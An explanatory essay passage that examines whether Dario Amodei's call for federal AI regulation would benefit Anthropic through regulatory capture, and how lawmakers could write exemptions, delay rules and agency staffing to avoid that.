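*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) raises the same suspicion by asking who stands to benefit most.

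The plan could help Anthropic in two ways. Compulsory audits and evaluators would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. Slowing every developer down would also tend to preserve their current ranking, and Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race.

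Congress could avoid the first problem fairly easily by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, as California and New York do. A small company could still build a dangerous model, but reaching the frontier takes a great deal of computing power, so few companies would be both exempt and dangerous.

Whether a speed limit favours the leader depends on how Congress writes it. If every company had to wait 75 days after each new model, a company three months behind would stay about three months behind. If the wait applied only to models stronger than anything already in use, it would mainly bind the leader, and the others could catch up while it waited. A company that wanted to protect its lead would prefer the first rule, so legislators could test Amodei's motives by proposing the second.

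Anthropic has already accepted a costly six-week delay to a leading model. Its share price still rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below its flotation price the week before. Investors may have expected the plan to hurt Anthropic's rivals more, or been relieved that the company was taking the danger seriously, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which.

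Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei, but their criticisms suggest different remedies. Sacks's concern is that Anthropic would benefit from federal rules. One remedy is to have no federal rules, but that leaves Anthropic writing its own thresholds. Karpf wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, which suggests that someone else should write the rules and that Amodei's support for a law is no reason to let him draft it.

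An outside body would need expertise that is scarce outside the companies. An agency whose staff had never trained a frontier model might copy its thresholds from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would then have captured the agency without lobbying, because the agency depended on its expertise. The agency could reduce this risk by hiring its own researchers, consulting rival developers, who have good reason to point out rules that favour Anthropic, and publishing its reasons when it sets a threshold. It would also need access to models during training, because a regulator that sees only finished products has to rely on the companies' account of how they were developed.
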